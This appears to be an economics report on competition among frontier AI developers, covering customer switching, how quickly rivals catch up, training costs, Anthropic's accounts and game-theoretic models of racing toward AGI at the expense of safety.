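Customers on OpenRouter can change supplier with one edit to their code. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when the market changes, these customers make about 12 percent of their remaining adjustment each week, so half is complete after about five and a half weeks and about 80 percent after three months. A new frontier version typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models one week after it reaches the marketplace, and its share within that application peaks about three weeks later.

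Models turn over at a similar speed on Vercel's gateway, where they have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic runs on models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). That half-life measures how quickly a model falls out of use, not how quickly buyers react to a change. Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, can also switch more easily than most AI customers.

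Customer size explains part of the contrast with VentureBeat's survey. Suppose switching takes $30,000 of engineering time and cuts a company's AI bill by a fifth. A company that spends $100,000 a month would recover the cost in six or seven weeks, while one that spends $1,000 a month would need more than 12 years. Market data are measured in tokens, so they mostly reflect large buyers, whereas VentureBeat's survey counts each respondent equally.

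Growth explains another part, because a company can leave its old applications alone and build new ones on a newer model. If its use of AI triples in a year and all the extra work goes to a rival, the original supplier's share of that customer falls from 100 percent to 33 percent, even though no existing application has switched models. This kind of lock-in protects a supplier's existing income, but not its share of a growing market.

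### Customers with several suppliers

Many companies can use more than one AI supplier. In September, 68 percent of the companies in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) used Google Cloud or Google's Gemini models in production, and 41 percent used OpenAI, so at least 9 percent used both. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andrey Fradkin as evidence that OpenRouter's customers also commonly use several models.

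Some companies use more than one model for a single task. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select the relevant background material, then sends the request to a larger one. A customer like this can gradually move work from one supplier to another without ending a contract.

Customers don't treat all models as interchangeable, though. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, studied 53 models from 11 providers between August 2025 and February 2026. If the price of one of the larger closed products rose 10 percent, demand for another closed product would rise by about 1.3 percent on average, but demand for an open-weight one would rise by less than 0.1 percent. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within the closed and open-weight groups than between them.

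Prices of individual models hardly changed in that period, so Lisk grouped each provider's models into tiers such as flagship and value. A tier's average price can fall just because customers choose cheaper models within it, which makes the measured response to price less reliable. The period also ended before open-weight models made their largest gains. Some of those gains came from new work rather than work taken from closed models, but the boundary between open-weight and closed models may be weaker now than Lisk found.

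### What could hold chatbot users

People who use a chatbot directly have no software to rework. They may stay because the assistant has stored information about them, came preset on their phone, or is included in office software they already pay for.

Bundling increases the lead in capability that a rival needs to win customers. If two chatbots each cost $20 a month, a user with no other reason to stay will pick whichever is noticeably better. If one comes free with software the user already has, the other must be worth $20 a month more to them, so a modest lead may no longer be enough.

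Stored information has a similar effect, which can grow stronger with use, unless the user can take that information to a rival. Unlike a company's engineering work, these ties survive a change of model, because the developer can put a new model behind the same assistant. They would therefore better protect a developer that slowed down. Neither the surveys nor the marketplace data measure how strong these ties are.

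### How long a lead lasts

A leader whose customers could easily switch might still be able to slow down if rivals took a long time to catch up. To measure how long catching up takes, Zhang and colleagues looked for months in which a developer's own release moved it clearly ahead of the average of the five leading developers. They found 47 such jumps between March 2024 and October 2026.

The average lead was 0.51 units of capability in the month of the release, or about half a year of frontier progress. It fell to 0.33 units after six months and 0.20 after twelve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leads close at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, so a lead halves in roughly 12 to 17 months. The estimate is imprecise, and the plausible half-life for the 47 jumps ranges from about six months to about four years.

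The measured rate is how fast a lead shrinks while the leading developer keeps releasing models. If that developer stopped while its rivals advanced at the frontier's usual pace, a lead of 0.51 units would be gone in six months. The measured rate therefore overstates how long a leader could stop releasing models and stay ahead.

Open-weight developers have also been catching up, roughly halving their gap to the frontier in two years, to 0.39 units in May 2026.

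### Copying and distillation

Rivals catch up partly by learning from the leader. The most disputed method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The technique is common, and DeepSeek used it to pass abilities from its R1 model to smaller models built on Meta's Llama. It is disputed when a firm distills a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Arbel and Tokson report that the campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced jokes from OpenAI's GPT-4. That is weaker evidence of distillation, because a model could learn to do the same from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web. Neither point shows how much of the Chinese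 developers' progress came from distillation.

Rivals can also imitate a model without access to its outputs or design. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release helped competitors by proving that the approach worked, which showed them where to direct their effort.

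How rivals catch up affects what would happen if the leader stopped. A follower that relies on distillation may get close to the leader but will struggle to go further once it has nothing new to copy, whereas one with its own successful research can overtake. A leader whose rivals were mostly copying could therefore slow down with less risk, as long as no other developer was advancing the frontier.

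### Why fast imitation can speed up or slow down a race

Fast imitation reduces the reward for leading because the lead doesn't last as long. In the step-by-step innovation model of Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, described earlier, doubling the rate of copying from 0.42 to 0.84 reduces a level firm's innovation from 0.85 steps a year to 0.63 when level firms each earn a quarter of a leader's profit.

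But that model doesn't let a follower overtake a leader in one step, so it leaves out much of the danger of standing still. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every closed developer stopped improving while open-weight models kept advancing, each closed developer would lose about 41 percent of its market share in a year. That figure uses the open-weight models' market position in spring 2026. When Zhang and colleagues separately add the effect of open-weight models closing another 0.36 units of the gap, as those models had over the previous two years, the yearly loss rises to about 66 percent. If customers are as reluctant to switch between closed and open-weight models as Lisk found, both figures are too high.

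The invented example below shows how the two effects combine. Profits are before the cost of building the next model.

| Time rivals need to copy a new model | Profit if the firm builds | Profit if it doesn't | Gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $12bn | $10bn | $2bn |
| Six months | $9bn | $4bn | $5bn |
| None, and the firm can copy rivals too | $4bn | $4bn | $0 |

When rivals need only six months to copy a model instead of two years, the firm earns less whether or not it builds a new model, but it has more reason to build because it would lose so much by not building. When copying is instant, the firm can wait for someone else to pay for the next model, and if every firm waits, nobody builds it.

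AI seems closest to the middle row. At Zhang and colleagues' estimate of θ, a model 0.39 units behind attracts only about a third as many customers as a frontier model at the same price. A leader that switched to following would save on research, but it would have to accept fewer customers or cut its prices. Following would be as profitable as leading only if imitation became much faster.

### Whether a lead could become permanent

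Arbel and Tokson expect no lasting winner because they think AI products have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep a market, and knowledge of how to build them spreads quickly through publications, open releases and staff who change employers. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Those leads depended on industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that outsiders couldn't easily copy. The part of an AI lead that comes from owning more computers may last longer than the part that comes from better methods.

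The opposite possibility is the subject of Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the research organisation RAND. It models two economies in which AI can do all human work, and asks when an early lead grows instead of shrinking. One route depends on two gaps between the leader and the follower, both measured in logarithms: x, in the quality of their AI, and z, in how widely they use it. In simplified form,

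yearly change in x = βz − cx,

yearly change in z = ρx − kz.

Here β is how much wider use improves the technology, for example by generating data, and ρ is how much better technology widens use. The rates c and k measure how fast each gap would close by itself. A small lead keeps growing if

βρ > ck.

Suppose β and ρ are both 0.3, and c and k are both 0.2. Then βρ is 0.09 and ck is 0.04, so the lead grows, eventually by about 10 percent a year. If c is 0.6 instead, ck is 0.12 and the lead shrinks.

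The choice of c therefore matters, and Sytsma never sets it above 0.30. Zhang and colleagues' central estimates for leading AI developers are 0.5 to 0.7, which already include any help that leaders got from wider use. The comparison isn't exact, because knowledge probably spreads more easily between companies than between rival economies. The developers' true rate could also be below 0.30. Still, the measured speed of catching up is evidence against this route for firms.

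A lead can also grow through investment. The richer economy buys more computers, uses AI more widely, learns from that use and grows richer. A shortage of computers can then protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to catch up. This seems less likely between companies, since a developer with lower revenue can still raise money from investors.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth the gap was on course to close. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. About five in eight simulations probably assumed that better AI directly speeds up its own improvement (a negative c). Those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82, or about 5 percent, ended with a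 gap that large.

Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues examined, even though individual leads in capability shrink. Its share moved between about a third and two thirds. It held its position by repeatedly replacing its models, and it released 8 of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in the period. Similarly, Sytsma's leading economy pulls away on the investment route only if it keeps spending its gains on more computers.

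## What the next model costs and whether it pays back

A developer must pay for its next model before it knows what buyers and rivals will do. If better models start to bring in less money, how soon the race slows depends on what each new model costs and who pays for it.

### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

A model's capability depends on training compute, data and the research behind its training methods. Developers usually increase compute and data together, because training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data. A model twice as large, trained on twice as much data, needs about four times the compute.

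If methods stay the same, each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. Hao and Merrill estimate that ten times the compute makes a model only about 1.4 times better at predicting text. If today's training run costs $100 million, an improvement of that size would cost $1 billion and the next one $10 billion.

Better methods and cheaper hardware offset much of this. By the figures given earlier, a dollar spent on training achieves about four times as much each year as the year before, so a result that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240 million in a year. A developer with a fixed budget could then take a 1.4-fold step roughly every 20 months, and would have to spend more to go faster.

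Falling costs are also a reason to wait. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that a large developer that stopped releasing models would lose most of its market share within a year. A leader would therefore probably lose far more money by waiting than it would save.

### What developers spend on research

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a frontier training run at between $100 million and $1 billion, a range they take from a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues. Developers rarely publish the cost of a single run, but Anthropic's accounts give a more recent indication of total research costs.

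Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Only about $2.4 billion of that went to serving customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the total went to research and development.

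That leaves about $6.5 billion in six months for research and anything else, more than six times the top of the range for one training run. Runs have probably become more expensive since 2024. Research compute also goes to experiments, failed attempts and work on several models at once.

### How much a version has to earn

Because a version loses its market share within months, it has little time to repay its cost. Zhang and colleagues add up what a frontier version earns over its life, discounting later income at 10 percent a year, and compare the total with its rate of revenue about a month after launch. If the market isn't growing, the total is only 0.40 years of revenue at that early rate, or about five months' worth.

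The version repays its development cost C if

m × M × R ≥ C,

where R is the early yearly revenue, M is the number of years' worth it earns over its life, and m is the margin left after the cost of serving customers. Suppose a version reaches $2 billion a year. In a market with no growth it earns $800 million over its life, and a 60 percent margin leaves $480 million to pay for development.

A growing market lowers the requirement. The table uses the 60 percent margin.

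| Yearly growth of the market | Lifetime revenue, in years of the early rate | Early yearly revenue needed per $1 billion of development cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $4.2 billion |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $3.1 billion |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $2.6 billion |
| About twelvefold | 1.20 | $1.4 billion |

The last row matches OpenRouter's growth. Zhang and colleagues think the two middle rows are more realistic because they are closer to the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue.

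The required revenue depends as much on the margin as on the growth rate. Research & Development World cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on serving its models rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent, and that its Opus 4.8 model earned above 85 percent. For the two middle rows, a 38 percent margin would raise the required revenue to between four and five times the development cost, and an 85 percent margin would lower it to about twice the cost.

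At 60 percent, a version that cost $1 billion to train needs to be bringing in about $3 billion a year within a month of launch to repay that cost. In mid-2025 that was nearly a third of OpenAI's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so a version could repay the same cost with less than 5 percent of the company's sales.

Recovering the whole research budget is harder. Suppose a developer spends $13 billion a year on research compute, about twice what Anthropic spent in the first half of the year, and releases four major versions. Each version would need early revenue of $8 billion to $10 billion a year to cover the compute, not counting researchers' pay.

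This calculation also slightly overstates the gain from the new version, because it counts all of the version's revenue. Without the new version, some of its customers would have kept paying for the developer's older models.

### Why firms invest anyway

Developers usually train a large base model and then turn it into several versions through further training, so they can spread the cost of the base across those versions. Suppose the base costs $1 billion and each version costs another $100 million. A developer with one version would have to recover $1.1 billion from it, but with four versions it would have to recover only $350 million from each. The early revenue needed from each version would fall from about $3 billion a year to about $1 billion.

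The developer also keeps the data, methods and software it built along the way. Zhang and colleagues treat this know-how as a separate asset. Its value declines only as fast as rivals close a lead, at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, compared with 3.2 for a version. Income that fades at a rate δ is worth

1/(r + δ)

years of its starting level, where r is the discount rate. With r at 0.10, a version that brings in $1 million a year is worth about $300,000, while know-how that brings in the same amount is worth about $1.4 million.

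No developer discloses how it divides its spending between the two. If a developer spent everything on versions, and its spending grew by 0.5 to 1 log point a year, only 14 to 24 percent of that spending would add to the value of what it owned. The rest would go to replacing versions that rivals had made obsolete.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough, after the cost of serving customers, to cover the value its model versions and know-how lost. This holds however the spending is divided, although excluding the cost of free users could change the result for OpenAI. The calculation assumes that know-how fades at 0.65 to 1 log point a year, which is at or above the top of the measured range.

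Know-how is valuable only if the developer expects to build another model with it. A developer that expected buyers to lose interest after the next release would have to recover nearly the whole cost from that release, so it could cut spending before sales fall.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and added third-quarter figures in November. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It reported a loss of $80 billion for those six months, but most of that was a non-cash charge for a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares.

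The third quarter was less profitable. The operating results below are from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the third-quarter compute figures are from the research firm Sacra.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
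| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Anthropic blames its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its other capacity. The operating loss also includes about $2 billion for matching charitable donations, which is unrelated to the cost of models.

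Future bills are much larger. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due within a year of 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to incur nearly half the total by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about $110 billion a year after the first year. To pay that and keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute costs, it would need revenue of about $190 billion a year, nearly three times its current rate.

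Anthropic's customers have promised far less. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are for arrangements that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. But Tully counts $441 billion that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

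These fixed bills could bankrupt a developer whose sales stopped growing, but until then they could keep the race going. Weaker demand may at first leave more compute for research, because a developer can train a new model at little extra cost on idle chips it has already agreed to pay for.

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge. The analyst Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that the annual rate of $50 billion mentioned earlier is only one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts of its spending, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's share sale is now expected in 2027.

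### Who can keep paying

Google and Meta can pay for AI models out of their advertising profits. Together with Amazon and Microsoft, they planned about $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of this spending is on data centres and chips, and not all of it is for the companies' own models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, so adding their spending to Anthropic's commitments would count some of the same data centres twice.

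A firm's other income matters most when its models lose money. Suppose two firms each lose $10 billion a year on AI. One earns $100 billion a year in profit from its other products, so it can continue for as long as its managers and shareholders accept a 10 percent cut in profit. The other has $20 billion in the bank and must find new investors within two years or spend less. If investors lose confidence, the second firm may have to slow down even if it hasn't lost any customers.

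A profitable parent company can also keep funding a model that earns little directly. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from Muse Wonder, its new frontier model, or Muse Spark Open, the open-weight model it gives away. But Meta, unlike Anthropic, could also drop out of the race and still have its main business.

Anthropic depends on investors but has a large reserve. It had raised $141 billion by October, according to Mowshowitz, and Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The reserve and the sale proceeds would together cover nearly three years of compute payments at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue.

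Investors had become more selective by then. In October, shares in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rent them out, fell 15.5 percent in a day on fears of higher interest rates. The yield on some of its bonds rose above 15 percent. Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator, cancelled its share sale, but Lambda, another operator, borrowed $1 billion against its chips. Patience thinks the difference was whether a creditworthy customer had agreed to pay for the capacity.

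A month later, investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That was below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had described as the anticipated range in October. Investors were still willing to fund a leading developer, but October's fall shows that interest rates can make the race more expensive even if demand for better models hasn't changed.

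### Whether investing too little is the greater risk

In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Google could use spare data centres for its other products, but with too little capacity it could lose its position in AI.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to spend $50 billion on capacity. If it doesn't invest and demand is strong, it loses $200 billion. If it invests and demand is weak, it can reuse half of what it built and loses $25 billion. Investing is worthwhile if the chance of strong demand is above about 11 percent. If the firm could reuse nothing, the chance would have to be above 20 percent. If investing wrongly would bankrupt the firm and cost its owners $400 billion, the chance would have to be above 67 percent. Pichai's argument therefore suits Google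 better than a developer that relies on investors.

Anthropic has a different reason to fear investing too little. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself.

The argument also depends on a missed opportunity being hard to recover. Customers in much of the AI market switch models within months, so a firm that falls behind can win them back if it builds a better model. It can also buy capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, although it will pay more. Overbuilding costs more if chips become outdated quickly. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers to five years, citing the pace of progress in AI.

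### When chips are scarce

Even a developer with plenty of money can't train on chips that don't exist. In *The Power Game*, laboratories and households share a fixed amount of compute, Q, and households always spend the same total amount, W. If the laboratories use T units for training, the price of a unit is

W/(Q − T),

and their training bill is

WT/(Q − T).

Suppose there are 100 units of compute, and households spend $100 billion a year on the units the laboratories don't use. If the laboratories use 50 units, each unit costs $2 billion and they pay $100 billion in total. If a fiercer race leads them to use 90, households spend the same $100 billion on 10 units instead of 50, so the price rises to $10 billion a unit and the laboratories' bill to $900 billion. The laboratories then spend nine times as much for 1.8 times the compute. Capability in this model rises with the square root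 of compute, so each laboratory's step forward is only about a third larger.

Anthropic's expensive short-term compute fits this account, although we can't tell from one company's bill how much of the price came from competition to train models. Supply also grows over time, because high prices encourage chipmakers and data-centre owners to expand, but this can be slow. Patience reports that the data-centre company Nscale may have to wait until the 2030s for a grid connection at a site near London.

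Scarcity also means that the race would speed up if ordinary users were satisfied. If households spend half as much on AI, the price of compute halves under *The Power Game*'s formula, which makes training cheaper. In the earlier example of two equal laboratories, the most profitable lead would then grow from a quarter of a unit, costing $250 million, to half a unit, costing $500 million.

If the prize for leading halved as well, the most profitable lead would return to a quarter of a unit, but it would cost only $125 million. Spending would be half its original level, yet capability would advance just as far. This could last only as long as existing chips remained useful, because lower prices would discourage companies from building more.

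## Gains outside the product market

A developer may want a better model even if no customer would pay more for it. The biggest reason may be a terminal prize, a large gain that a firm expects from being first to reach some future level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, define AGI as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. They say the rewards for reaching it first could include influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage.

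Nobody has won such a prize yet, so most of what we know about its effect on a race comes from theory.

### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and none of them sells a product. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

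A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers each get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number μ measures how much capability matters relative to shortcuts. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. Capability usually decides the race if μ is 10, but shortcuts matter far more than capability if μ is 0.1.

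Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, so they all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when

se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

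If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Adding teams raises this chance because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

Knowing more about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams cut safety the most. If everyone's capability is public, a leader ahead of the second team by Δ chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, because a close follower could otherwise overtake it by cutting its own precautions. The table applies the formulas at full enmity (e = 1).

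| Teams | μ | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

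The teams in the model have no customers, so a fall in sales can't change any of these results. The teams also can't drop out or choose how much to spend, so the model explains how developers behave once they are racing for a prize, but not whether they would keep paying to race.

A faster race can add risk even if no lab cuts the share of computing power it puts into safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the labs' payoffs don't include sales. Each lab puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, and a faster race leaves less time for that research to build up. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They reach it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three faced the same limit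 on the share of computing power going to capability research, the race would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. Making every lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, without limiting its speed, would only cut the risk to 54 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The calculation therefore can't prove that a prize would make labs race this fast, but it shows how much the prize would have to explain. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the risk added up over time) by 0.083. Without the prize, a lab that is impatient and bears only part of the risk it creates would turn down a month's delay only if the delay lowered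 the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the prize has to account for the difference.

### Why a shared disaster may not stop a race

Tan (2025, revised 2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the risk of a disaster, however large, won't frighten everyone into waiting if the disaster would hurt the loser as much as the winner.

Tan's formal model has two countries, though the paper applies the same reasoning to firms. The first to deploy AGI, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them D. More time for safety research raises π. The expected payoffs are

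leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

But the leader expects to gain overall only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

If V lies between the two thresholds, a range Tan calls the suicide region, each player would rather deploy than be second, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

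Suppose the investment costs $100 billion, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing from it, and a disaster would cost each side $2 trillion. Leading beats following if the AGI is worth more than $125 billion, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than $625 billion. If the AGI is worth $400 billion, the leader expects to lose $180 billion and the follower $400 billion. Doubling the cost of the disaster widens the suicide region between the two thresholds, because it raises the second to $1.125 trillion and leaves the first at $125 billion.

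The result depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that a rival will deploy if the player waits, with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing $180 billion. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where a country can keep the peace by not attacking, so the size of the disaster deters it.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to lead. In the example, if it puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, leading saves it an expected $100 billion in disaster costs. That covers the whole investment, so it would rather lead than follow even if the AGI earned nothing. Tan says Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified racing in roughly this way. Weaker sales wouldn't reduce this motive, and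 greater fear of AI would increase it.

Sharing the AGI's value would weaken the race. If the follower in the example were guaranteed 44 percent of that value, neither side would deploy until the AGI was worth $1.125 trillion, the point at which the two together expect to gain.

### When sales stop rewarding speed

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the players in Tan's earn nothing while competing for the prize. Abraham and colleagues include income earned during the race, so we can use their model to study what happens when that income disappears.

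In their model, two countries develop AI at either a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. AGI arrives in any year with probability q and ends the game. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either has accelerated, both also bear a cost c for the added risk. A country at the normal pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. Until AGI arrives, each country earns C a year if both keep the normal pace, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. In this notation, neither has a reason to break away from the normal pace if

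q × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < (1 − q) × (C − F).

Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion more than losing, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. That improvement is worth $200 billion. The table shows how large the shared cost c must be for both countries to stay at the normal pace without either wanting to accelerate alone.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given year | Accelerating earns $20bn a year more | Accelerating makes no difference to income | Accelerating costs $20bn a year more |
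|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $580bn | $200bn | no shared cost needed |
| 20% | $280bn | $200bn | $120bn |
| 50% | $220bn | $200bn | $180bn |

As buyers stop rewarding better models, faster development still costs more but no longer earns more, so a country moves from the left of the table towards the right. Restraint becomes easier to maintain, especially when AGI seems far away. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within the year, current sales hardly affect the decision to race.

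Countries may keep racing even when restraint is possible. Once one country accelerates, both face the added risk whatever the other does, so c drops out of the other's decision, as it does in Tan's model. Suppose accelerating costs an extra $20 billion a year. If the yearly chance of AGI is 20 percent, matching a rival that has accelerated is worth $40 billion in expected prize money and costs an expected $16 billion, so both keep racing. If the chance is 5 percent, matching is worth $10 billion and costs $19 billion, so the race ends. Lost sales can therefore stop a race when AGI seems distant, but not when it seems close.

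Abraham and colleagues assume that accelerating changes who gets to AGI first but doesn't bring it sooner. They also assume that somebody will eventually build it. If people came to doubt that AGI would ever be built, the expected prize would shrink and interim income would matter more.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, take the opposite approach and leave out the terminal prize, so their two firms race only for continuing profits. Each firm can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. When the best model is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, which is smaller than α. If the yearly risk of disaster is a constant λ, there are three cases:

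- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race and can't keep to the pace of safety research;
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may do either;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium.

The difference α − β is each firm's gain when both advance together, so it roughly matches the absolute return. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the risk is 4 percent a year. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 30 percent (α) and lowers its rival's by 10 percent (β). The two cutoffs are then 10 and 15 percent, and the firms race because the risk is below both. If buyers stop paying for the improvement, α falls to just over 10 percent and the cutoffs fall to almost zero and 5 percent. The risk is now between the cutoffs, so racing can continue but restraint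 is also possible. If customers also stop moving to the better model, both cutoffs fall close to zero and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Development costs nothing in this model, so only fear of disaster slows the firms down. Without a terminal prize, even a modest fear can be enough to slow them once better models stop earning more from sales.

Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival responds. In an extension, there is a delay before a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. With the original 30 and 10 percent effects on profit, an 11 percent yearly risk and a discount rate of 25 percent, restraint lasts only if the delay is shorter than about 17 months. At a 14 percent risk, the limit is almost ten years. Developers already use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest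 that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on these models.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, adds that slow detection can make both firms race until disaster strikes, even though they would stop if each could see at once that the other had stopped. In one of its examples, firms with instant detection stop by the time the yearly risk of disaster equals the percentage profit gain from another year's progress. If that gain is 10 percent from buyers valuing the progress and 10 percent from taking the rival's customers, the firms stop by the time the risk reaches 20 percent. If buyers no longer valued the progress itself, they would stop by 10 percent.

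### Using models to build better models

A developer can benefit from a better model by using it in its own research. Much AI research is software engineering, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, so a model that writes good software helps its developer build the next one. If a firm spends $13 billion a year on research and its models let it do 25 percent more work for the same money, the firm could do its current research for $10.4 billion.

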